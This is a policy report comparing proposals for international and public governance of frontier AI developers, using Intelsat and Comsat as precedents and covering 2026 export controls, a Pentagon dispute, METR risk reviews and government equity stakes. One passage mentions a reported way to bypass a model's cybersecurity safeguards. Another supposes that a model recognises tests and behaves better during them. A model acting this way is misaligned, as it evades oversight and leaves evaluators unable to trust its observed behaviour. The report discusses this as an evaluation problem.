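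The committee was supposed to seek unanimity. If it couldn't agree, a simple majority decided ordinary matters, so the United States could decide them alone. Fourteen kinds of important decisions, including those on satellite types, budgets, large contracts and prices, needed votes totalling at least 12.5 points more than the largest member's quota. For some decisions about the early satellites, that margin fell to 8.5 points if the committee had not agreed within 60 days.

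Suppose that Comsat wanted to give an American company a $10 million contract for an early satellite, and every European member objected.

| | Votes (percent) |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Japan | 2.0 |
| **Total in favour** | **69.5** |
| European members, against | 30.5 |
| Needed during the first 60 days | 73.5 |
| Needed after 60 days | 69.5 |

The Europeans could delay the contract for 60 days, but then it would pass with exactly enough votes. If Japan, Canada or Australia also objected, the contract would fail even after the delay. The United States needed some support from its allies, but nothing important could pass without its votes, since the other members together had only 39 percent.

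The lower margin did not apply to later generations of satellites, so a united Europe could at first block those indefinitely. Europe's power shrank as other countries joined. Once new members from outside Europe held about 4.4 percent of the votes, they and Canada, Australia and Japan could together give the United States the 12.5 points it needed without European support. Many countries did join, though some brought very few votes. Yugoslavia, for example, became the 74th member in February 1970 with a quota of 0.10 percent (COMSAT, 1970).

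Forethought notes that the committee made most of its decisions unanimously. The voting rules may still have mattered, because Comsat had little reason to propose anything it knew the Europeans would block.

Comsat held most of the votes and also had influence as the system's manager. It recommended the satellites, prepared the budgets and ran the contracts, so it wrote most of the proposals. The committee could restrain Comsat by setting its pay as manager and by rejecting contracts above $500,000. The committee could also choose technicians from member countries to help assess designs, if Comsat agreed.

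### What did members pay and receive?

The founders expected the satellites to cost $200 million. Under the original quotas, the United States would pay $122 million, Britain $16.8 million and the Vatican $100,000. Members did not have to contribute beyond the original estimate, but if others paid more, the quotas would change accordingly.

Members also paid for the satellite capacity they used. The price covered running costs, wear on the satellites and a return on the money invested. Intelsat credited the charges for wear and the return to members according to their quotas, so a country that used little capacity could still earn a return. Members owned their own ground stations, but each station needed the committee's approval before it could use the satellites.

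Manufacturing contracts had to go to the supplier with the best equipment at the best price. The committee tried to spread the work among members in proportion to their quotas only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time. This gave European companies a chance at work without promising them a fixed share. A fixed share could have made the satellites slower and more expensive to build.

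Members also received technical information. They could use inventions made under Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only for equipment in Intelsat's system. The agreement excluded information about rockets and launches, which was important because the same rockets could serve as long-range missiles. The United States thus shared its satellite technology but could keep the most militarily valuable technology to itself.

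### Why did the United States agree to renegotiate?

COMSAT News (1969) attributed the temporary terms to the fact that satellites were developing rapidly and no one could foresee everything that would matter. Forethought emphasises bargaining power. Both sides expected Europe to catch up in technology and so get better terms later. The United States cared most about the early choices, especially the type of satellite, and was willing to promise its partners more influence afterwards.

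The 1964 agreement required the committee to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969, to take effect a year later. But the interim terms would remain in force until new ones replaced them, so the United States lost nothing by a delay. Negotiators agreed on a text in May 1971, after Japan and Australia proposed a compromise, and it took effect in February 1973, three years later than planned.

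The United States made three large concessions:

- It accepted a cap of 40 percent on its votes, however much it used the system.
- Comsat would hand over management to Intelsat's own staff by 1979.
- Members could set up separate regional systems through an agreed procedure. The interim arrangements had disallowed regional systems, and the United States had wanted to keep it that way.

The new organisation also had an assembly in which every country had one vote, although votes in another of its bodies were still weighted by use. In *INTELSAT*, Levy (1975) attributes the organisation's form to politics as well as technology.

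The United States gave up control of Intelsat only after it had achieved its main aims and the decisions it cared about most had been made. By 1973, Intelsat had chosen the geostationary orbit and covered the world. This makes its renegotiation a less encouraging precedent for AI. Forethought points out that a country that expects its lead in AI to grow would have less reason to promise to give up influence later. Its allies might also get more votes only after the important decisions had been made.

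### Three ways to share an AI project

The proposals for AI are about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Forethought's report on Intelsat, by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, defines AGI as an AI model, or several working together, that can match the most capable people at nearly all economically valuable mental work. The report recommends considering Intelsat as a model, but it does not argue that an international project is the best approach or work out how one would operate.

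MacAskill attempted a detailed design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he describes as work in progress. He uses a stricter definition of AGI, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The definition affects the timetable, because his draft treaty would require permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The interim rules, which favour the United States, would therefore cover the invention of AGI and perhaps the years just after it.

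| Proposal | Owners | Who decides | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's design for Forethought | Governments, with some shares for companies | The US on most matters; major decisions need allied support | Need permission for very large training runs in member countries |
| Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | A partnership of the US, its allies and companies | The US government, after consulting the others | Gradually join the project, or build smaller models |
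| Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* | Private and public investors worldwide | Shareholders and managers, within government rules | Either several companies compete or governments favour one |

#### MacAskill's 52 percent

MacAskill proposes nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI, as Intelsat hired satellite makers.

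The United States would own 52 percent and the other founders would share 15 percent. Countries that had agreed not to train frontier models would receive 10 percent, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 percent. The United States could settle most questions alone, but major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values developers should give it, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

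If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points for a major decision, or about 31 percent of everyone else's votes. Intelsat's original rule was close to this, at 32 percent. But companies would have no votes. If they bought all 23 percent and the project counted only countries' shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, which is more than the two-thirds needed for a major decision.

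Only the rule about founders would then restrain the US, and MacAskill's draft treaty omits that rule. A final treaty would need to include it or cap the US share of votes regardless of who bought the remaining shares.

MacAskill also proposes physical checks that Intelsat did not have. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could switch off the data centres. The project would encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and divide them among the founders. The project could decrypt them only if two-thirds of the founders agreed. These checks are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project after AGI arrives, when voting rights alone might not restrain it.

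#### Belfield's partnership

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks the United States would probably refuse to share formal voting power with its allies. He expects it would notify and consult them, and they could object or leave. His main comparison is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who paid part of the cost and received limited access to the technology. He acknowledges that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

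The partnership would start with one pilot project and invest more if it succeeded. Later, chip makers might sell their newest chips first, or even only, to the partnership, so that most of the largest training runs took place there. Belfield ranks the partnership above private or purely national projects on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. He considers a national project more secure and his own proposal the least feasible of the three.

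He worries that voting among countries could cause gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. Intelsat's interim rules suggest a way around this, because the United States could block any proposal and the committee still reached most decisions unanimously. The right to leave is a weaker protection for allies. Intelsat's members could leave on three months' notice, but still owed money for contracts already signed. An ally that left an AI project after supplying chips and money might also leave behind a very powerful model.

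#### Bostrom's shareholders

Bostrom, a philosopher, would keep AGI in private companies and let people and governments around the world buy shares. He thinks ordinary company law would be quicker to use than a new treaty and perhaps more reliable. The company's home government, probably the United States, could still block unsafe products or stop development, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special taxes on it or force foreign owners to sell.

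RCA limited foreigners' combined share of the votes to 20 percent, whereas Bostrom suggests that investors from any single country might own up to 20 percent of an AI company. He argues that this would give rivals such as China a reason to want the company to succeed. It would also be more inclusive than a US government project, which would exclude about 96 percent of the world's population from ownership.

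Owning shares may not bring much influence, however. Bostrom suggests different classes of shares, some with one vote and others with as many as 1,000. If a company issued a million one-vote shares and 2,000 shares with 1,000 votes each, the holders of those 2,000 would have two-thirds of the votes and only 0.2 percent of the profits. If foreign investors held the one-vote shares, they would receive nearly all the profits but could be outvoted on every decision.

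### Could a shared project keep a secret?

AGI would probably have much greater military value than communications satellites. Intelsat could exclude rockets from its technical sharing and still provide a useful telephone service. Separating the dangerous part of an AI project would be much harder, because the same model might help with office work, cyberattacks and weapons research. A thief who copied the model's weights would also have a working model, whereas a country that stole satellite plans would still need a rocket.

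MacAskill and Hadshar admit that the United States might refuse to share such technology, and that its export laws could make sharing difficult. They suggest giving full access to only a few trusted countries and less access to other members. They also raise the possibility that AI could help check that nobody was using the models for military purposes.

Belfield would put the computers in the United States and let its security agencies protect them. He notes that Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen, passed atomic secrets from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union, but several Americans also spied on the project, so excluding foreigners would not remove the risk. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company could reliably stop criminal gangs or its own staff from stealing a model, so a shared project might still be safer than a private one.

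Protecting a model from thieves can conflict with protecting it from the host country. Belfield's plan makes it easier for the United States to guard the model, but also to take sole control of it. MacAskill's plan makes a takeover harder by spreading out the computers and the encrypted weights, but this gives spies more places to attack. Dividing the weights protects them best while they are in storage. Once the founders allow the project to decrypt and use a model, the country where it runs has a chance to copy it.

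Bostrom recognises that the United States might stop AI companies from selling their best systems abroad, even to countries that owned shares. Rivals would then have good reason to continue their own projects. He replies that a purely American government project would give them even more reason. The comparison is fair, but it means that shared ownership might make a race less intense without ending it.

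### Do chip makers give allies more power?

In the early 1960s European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite system, but realised they lacked the technology. America's allies are in a stronger position on AI. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of some of the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. MacAskill and Hadshar think this makes an agreement more attractive to the United States, though allies with more power may also bargain for longer.

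Belfield suggests that allies could even threaten to start their own project with European money and Asian chips. He doubts they would go through with it, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military protection. The threat might still win them better terms, since losing their help would slow an American project.

This advantage may not last, because the United States could build more chip factories of its own or acquire enough chips to finish building AGI. Allies would therefore do best to negotiate before they deliver the chips, and to ask for something they can still use afterwards, such as MacAskill's off switches.

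MacAskill weakens this strategy by leaving Taiwan off his list of founders. He does this to make it easier for China to join later, and Taiwan could still become an ordinary member. But the founders would then have to restrain the United States without the country that makes the most important chips. Taiwan also seems to have little reason to commit its supplies to the project on those terms.

### One project or several?

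MacAskill wants the project to have at least a temporary monopoly on AGI. If no competitor were close behind, the developers could pause for a few months to fix a safety problem without losing their lead. Members would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power unless the project approved them. Non-members that also followed this rule would get cheap access to AI and a share of the profits, while those that refused would lose AI-related trade.

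Whoever controlled the only project would have enormous power. MacAskill lists this danger among his main doubts, along with bureaucracy and poor decisions. He replies that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than any one of them alone, because each member would fear the others and demand safeguards. That argument depends on allies being able to enforce the safeguards, so the details of votes and off switches are very important.

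Belfield accepts that his plan might reduce the number of Western frontier projects from about four to one and leave less room for experiments. He argues that rising costs are already concentrating AI in a few companies, and that courts and Congress would need to supervise the partnership closely. But even a few competing companies can expose one another's mistakes and offer customers a choice, so losing that competition would be a serious drawback.

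Intelsat had rivals despite its near-monopoly. The Soviet Union launched a competing organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971, and Intelsat's own members built domestic and regional systems. Cowhey and Aronson's *The Great Satellite Shootout* describes how would-be private competitors, led by Orion, a company with no satellites, also challenged Intelsat from March 1983. These rivals threatened Intelsat's income but not anyone's safety. If a single AI project slowed down to deal with a dangerous model, however, a rival that kept going could defeat the purpose.

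Bostrom points out that shared ownership by itself would not prevent competing projects. Countries would also need to agree to ban them and be able to detect violations. He does not take a side on whether one company or several would be better, and his model could work with either.

Intelsat moved closer to Bostrom's model in 2001, when it became a private company and its member countries kept a small organisation to supervise it. Under the amended *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), each country has one vote in this organisation, which can take the company to arbitration. Countries could supervise several AI companies this way without owning or merging them. But Intelsat's remaining duties are to keep countries connected, serve customers who depend on it and treat users fairly. An AI supervisor would sometimes need to stop a company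 from providing a service, and much faster than arbitration usually allows.

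## How far does a frontier AI developer resemble these companies?

A frontier AI developer is like Comsat or AT&T in that private investors pay for something the economy and the armed forces may come to depend on. But AI developers have several rivals, whereas Comsat and AT&T had little or no competition. AI developers also buy their own computers, while Comsat relied on government rockets. An AI model is much easier to copy than a telephone network, and its safety is much harder to measure than a network's coverage.

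### Competition

Congress worried about who would own Comsat because it expected only one satellite system. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten American firms developing frontier AI. Customers can switch between these firms, so there is less need for the price controls that regulators imposed on AT&T. A developer would also find it harder to protect its existing business by hiding an invention, as Bell Labs did with the answering machine, because a rival would probably release something similar.

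But competition makes expensive public duties harder to sustain. AT&T could pay for Bell Labs out of telephone bills because its customers had no other provider. An AI developer that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers within months. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, but considers this a poor quarter compared with OpenAI's.

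Anthropic's safety policy once committed it to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk, whatever its rivals did. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company dropped that commitment in the third version of the policy, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic can still choose to slow down, but the policy no longer requires it to do so alone. Slowing down alone would put a developer at a disadvantage, and so would a charter that imposed burdensome duties on it, unless the government gave it something valuable in return or bound its rivals too.

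### Who can hold a developer to its mission?

OpenAI and Anthropic have built some restraints into their ownership. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business, appoints its directors and can replace them at any time. The business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this restructuring after OpenAI made several commitments to them. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the foundation can stop a model's release. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance. These commitments are the nearest equivalent to section 403 of the Comsat Act, because public officials outside the company can act if it breaks them.

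The foundation's independence is less certain. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would mostly have been supervising themselves. OpenAI promised that within a year at least two of them, including the head of the safety committee, would not be on the company's board.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, with the stated purpose of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its first public sale of shares, describes who will control the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders will jointly hold one special share with 50.1 percent of the votes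 on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

The Trust has much more formal power than the President had over Comsat's board. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks better suited to general corporate governance than to AI safety. The founders' votes do not depend on how many ordinary shares they own, whereas Comsat's carriers lost board seats as they sold their stock.

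Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its purposes, but the people its public purpose is supposed to benefit cannot. To sue, shareholders need 2 percent of the shares or, once the company is listed, as little as $2 million worth. This is a weak safeguard, because directors have wide discretion over the balance and investors seldom object when a company puts profit first.

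Google DeepMind and xAI have no comparable structure. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more independence from Google, but Google ended the talks in 2021. xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation in 2024 and became part of SpaceX in February 2026.

| Developer | Who can remove directors | Who can enforce a public mission |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The foundation; two state attorneys general; shareholders with a large enough stake |
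| Anthropic | The Trust, for the majority; shareholders, led by the founders, for the rest | The Trust; shareholders with a large enough stake |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, among whom Google's two founders have most of the votes | Nobody outside Alphabet |
| xAI | SpaceX's shareholders, among whom Elon Musk has most of the votes | Nobody outside SpaceX |

### Computers instead of rockets

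Comsat accepted public duties partly because it could not reach orbit without NASA. AI developers instead get their computing power from private suppliers. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to buying about $800 billion of computing power, which is several hundred times what Comsat raised from shareholders in 1964, after adjusting for inflation. He adds that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. xAI's parent company sells launches to the government.

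The government therefore has little to offer frontier AI developers that they cannot buy elsewhere, which makes it hard to persuade them to accept a voluntary charter. It can still take things away from them, as it did twice in 2026.

#### The Fable 5 order

On 12 June 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to the models, even inside the United States. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone. The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

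Officials worried about a possible way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of its kind of export control powers.

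The government relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to selected government organisations. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" and of Anthropic's commitment to work on standards for security assessments. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce and points out that Anthropic's planned share sale gave it a reason to settle.

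OpenAI came under similar pressure when the administration asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. It began a restricted preview on 26 June but objected that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the government had lifted that restriction as well by the end of July, through informal negotiations.

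The government got commitments from Anthropic in 18 days, far faster than Congress could have written a charter. But the order worked so well partly by accident. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, its American customers would have kept their access and the company would have been under much less pressure.

The process was also hard to contest, because Anthropic and OpenAI had no fixed criteria to meet and no set procedure for getting their models approved. By contrast, the FCC heard every side and published its reasons when it made its 1966 decision about Comsat's customers, though the decision favoured the carriers. Ten days before the Fable 5 order, President Trump signed an executive order that set up only voluntary vetting. Both companies have asked for a formal process, and Anthropic wants one in statute.

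#### The dispute with the Defense Department

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, used its power as a customer. Anthropic's terms did not let customers use Claude to watch Americans en masse or to wage "lethal autonomous warfare". Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered in January 2026 that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on the court's opinion:

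- On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept.
- On 26 February Anthropic refused.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk.
- On 6 March the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the decision in court, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Two of the three judges found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude was a security risk in the department's systems or those of its contractors, and the third dissented. Anthropic was considering its options after the ruling, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

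Anthropic still has some government work. By 9 September it had added a newer model, Fable 5.1, to its platform for government customers, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026).

Unlike the telegraph companies that secretly gave Americans' messages to the NSA, Anthropic refused openly and asked a court to decide. But rivals make such a refusal easier to punish, because the department can buy from someone else. The Army exploited the same weakness in ITT's position in 1945, once Western Union had agreed to help.

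The department also has a reasonable case. Elected governments and courts normally decide what the armed forces may do, and it is odd to settle that in a supplier's contract. Comsat's charter made the President responsible for ensuring that the satellites were available for government use. A similar clause for AI would have to specify whether a developer could refuse a lawful military use, or the same dispute would return.

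### Can anyone measure safety?

Anyone could check whether Comsat met its duty of global coverage by counting the countries with ground stations. AI safety can't be checked with a similar count, as outside reviews of Anthropic's own risk assessment show.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report in which it argued that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The report covered three dangers: misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions), AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. It is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, so Anthropic does document its risk assessments at length.

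In October, METR, a research group that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

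Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had convinced them. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their reassurance therefore applies only to models with similarly limited abilities.

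METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had also updated the threshold for automated AI research. The update may have been sensible, but a legal duty would do little to constrain a company that could change the standard by itself. METR (2026) also did not think Anthropic's February report adequately supported the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

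More testing would not fully solve the problem. Suppose an evaluator runs 3,000 tests and sees no dangerous behaviour. If the tests resemble real use, the evaluator can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000 (roughly three divided by the number of tests). A model that handles three million tasks a day could still fail up to 3,000 times a day. And if the model recognises tests and behaves better during them, the evaluator learns very little about real use. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its report.

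Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might undermine human control. A charter that only required a developer to be safe would have the same weakness as Comsat's broad purposes, which could justify almost any decision. Regulators can more easily enforce specific actions, such as giving evaluators access or reporting incidents within a set time. The FCC could penalise Marlink because it could count the employees the company had failed to submit for vetting. But a developer could take every required action and still build a dangerous model.

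Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of frontier regulation, at least for now, is the more modest one of helping governments and the public understand the risks. A duty to disclose evidence would help with that even before people agree on how to measure safety.

### Weights that anyone can copy

When the government took over the telephones in 1918, it got wires and exchanges that stayed where they were, and it could return them a year later. An AI developer's main asset is a file of model weights. If a thief copied it, revoking the developer's licence afterwards would not get the copy back. Limits on foreign shareholders, which protected RCA fairly well, do nothing to stop this kind of theft. The security duties in an AI charter would have to cover computers and employees much more closely. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that some of these dangers, such as careless handling of secret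 algorithms or an employee sabotaging a safety system, are not tied to any particular model.

However, a government can stop a model much more easily than it could stop a telegraph network, as long as the weights stay on the developer's own servers. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide in a day. A developer that publishes its weights permanently gives up the ability to withdraw the model.

Ease of copying also makes public inspection harder. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say they depended on redacted evidence, but readers could not check them. The FCC could publish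 the telegraph companies' profits in 1966 without this problem, because profit figures did not show rivals how to build a cable.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions was plausible, and publishing such details could make the race between developers worse. A government inspector with a legal right to see everything would solve only part of the problem, since the public would still have to trust the inspector.

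### Keeping up with the technology

A law that describes the technology can go out of date quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of SB 1047, a California bill, vetoed by the governor in September 2024, that would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. That year OpenAI introduced o1, which improved its answers by spending longer on each question instead of relying mainly on a larger training run. The smaller o1-mini was almost certainly below the bill's threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies, for example those that spend more than a certain amount on AI research each year.

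This difference favours charters, which apply to a company rather than a product. Congress did not specify an orbit in the Comsat Act, so the company could choose geostationary satellites without a new law.

The pace of change is a bigger problem for supervision. Congress asked Comsat for an annual report, which was adequate when a new generation of satellites took about two years. METR published its first review of Anthropic's August report 97 days after the report's assessment date. Anthropic had put Fable 5.1 on its government platform six weeks before that review appeared. Reviewing each major model before its release would keep the evidence current, but evaluators would have less time to examine it, and the developer would be waiting to sell the model.

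## What forms of public ownership and oversight are proposed for AI developers?

The public could gain some control over AI developers through shares, or through a body that can inspect models and block the release of dangerous ones. US policymakers have often discussed shares. In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Wu (2026) asks which kinds of government ownership would redistribute the gains from AI and which would strengthen public oversight. A government can easily get one without the other. For example, it can own a tenth of a company and have no say in its decisions, or own a single share that lets it block a factory closure.

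### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would tax companies in shares instead of money. Any company with at least $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics would give half of its equity to a public fund. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them, so that the public would own part of only the AI business. By comparison, AT&T had almost two years to separate its local telephone companies after it agreed to do so in 1982.

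American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* explains that companies would have to issue new shares to pay the tax. A company with 100 shares would create another 100 for the government, so an investor's 10 percent stake would fall to 5 percent. The company would lose no cash, but its existing shareholders would bear the cost.

The government would receive shares of every class, which matters because founders often hold shares with extra votes. Suppose a company has 900 shares with one vote each, and its founders hold another 100 with ten votes each. The founders have 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, or 53 percent. After the tax, the government would have 1,900 of 3,800 votes, and the founders' share would fall to 26 percent. With exactly half of the votes, the government could block any proposal that needed a majority, but would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass its own.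 It is less clear how this would work at Anthropic, where the founders' single special share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, because a second share could not also carry 50.1 percent.

#### Where would the money come from?

The bill's summary estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Each year it would pay out 5 percent of its value, or $350 billion, which is a little over $1,000 for every American. But the same money is also meant to help pay for health care, education and housing.

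A shareholder receives cash only when the company pays dividends or the shareholder sells, and both would be difficult here. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) valued 5 percent of Anthropic at $48.25 billion in July 2026, which puts the whole company at $965 billion. To pay the government an annual dividend of 5 percent on the value of the government's half, Anthropic would have to pay its other shareholders at the same rate, for a total of about $48 billion a year. That is more than 70 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its pace in the third quarter of 2026, before paying for any computing power.

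The fund could sell shares instead. If it sold 5 percent of its holding each year, a 50 percent stake would shrink to about 30 percent after ten years, and the government's votes would shrink with it. The American Action Forum reads the bill as fixing the stake at 50 percent permanently, which would make large sales impossible.

#### Who would use the votes?

A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and choose representatives on each company's board. The President would nominate the commissioners from a list that Congress supplied, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. One seat would go to an AI safety expert, and others to people representing labour, privacy, public safety and the management of large funds.

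The commission's representatives would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company". Shareholders could not sue them for this, or sue other directors who agreed with them.

This would correct a weakness in Comsat's board, since Congress never defined the role of the President's directors. As directors, the representatives should also see board papers, which would give the government better information than most shareholders get. But the five goals are as broad as Comsat's were. A representative could comply with the law by voting either to keep a data centre open to protect its workers or to close it to protect the environment.

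The Independent Commission for Democratic AI might also be less independent than its name suggests. Thomas points out that, after the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter*, the President can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. If that applied to the commissioners, a President could remove them because of how they voted, although their replacements would still have to come from Congress's list.

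The bill has made little progress. Sanders was its only sponsor, and BillTrack50 (2026) records no action since the bill was referred to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. It will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first. If it did pass, companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

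### Five percent from OpenAI

OpenAI's offer is much smaller. In April 2026 it proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" to give citizens a share in the growth from AI, and by July its executives had reportedly suggested giving the government 5 percent of the company. The stake would have been worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. Deutscher said the talks were at an early stage.

None of these reports mentions a board seat or a veto, and the shares' ordinary votes would achieve little because the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors. But a 5 percent stake would be large enough to let the government sue the directors for neglecting OpenAI's public purpose. Delaware law also lets shareholders inspect certain company records if they have a proper reason. These rights are modest, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware already have stronger ones under the promises OpenAI made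 to them in 2025.

Even a gift of shares would probably require legislation because, according to American Action Forum's *AI*, Congress would have to create the fund, choose an agency to hold the shares and decide how to spend any proceeds.

OpenAI might gain a lot by giving the government a small equity stake. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End* suggests that such a stake may cost a company less than harsh regulation, an antitrust case or a break-up. This would be a bad deal for the public if officials accepted the shares in place of rules. The government could take the shares and still regulate OpenAI, but it would be wise to settle the rules first.

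#### What President Trump has said

President Trump has been friendly to the idea but has not committed to it. On 5 June he told reporters that a partnership with the AI companies "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Officials had discussed putting shares into a national investment fund or into "Trump Accounts", the government's savings accounts for children, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. If children owned the shares directly, the government might not get any voting rights.

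In a TIME interview published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising AI companies. When the interviewers asked why the government did not take shares in them, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Stan (2026) reports in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* that Anthropic and the administration had both denied discussing a stake in Anthropic. Trump also repeated that he opposed AI regulation because it could put companies out of business. This suggests that his administration would treat shares as a source of income, and perhaps of informal influence, without adding new safety rules.

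### Golden shares and the Intel stake

A golden share gives a government control without much ownership. The company's articles list certain decisions that require the consent of whoever holds the share. Even a shareholder with 99 percent of the ordinary shares cannot overrule the holder on those decisions.

Britain kept such a share, with a face value of £1, when it sold just over half of British Telecom in 1984. The company needed the government's consent to change certain articles, including one that barred any person or group from holding 15 percent or more of the voting shares, so in practice the government could block a takeover. The government could also appoint two directors. A new government gave up the share in 1997, after the telephone market had opened to competition.

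The US government obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel in June 2025, as a condition of letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick published the main terms. Without the President's consent, the company could not:

- move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, or move the company out of the United States
- change its name
- reduce, waive or delay $14 billion of promised investment
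- transfer production or jobs abroad
- close or idle plants before agreed dates, except in the ordinary course of business

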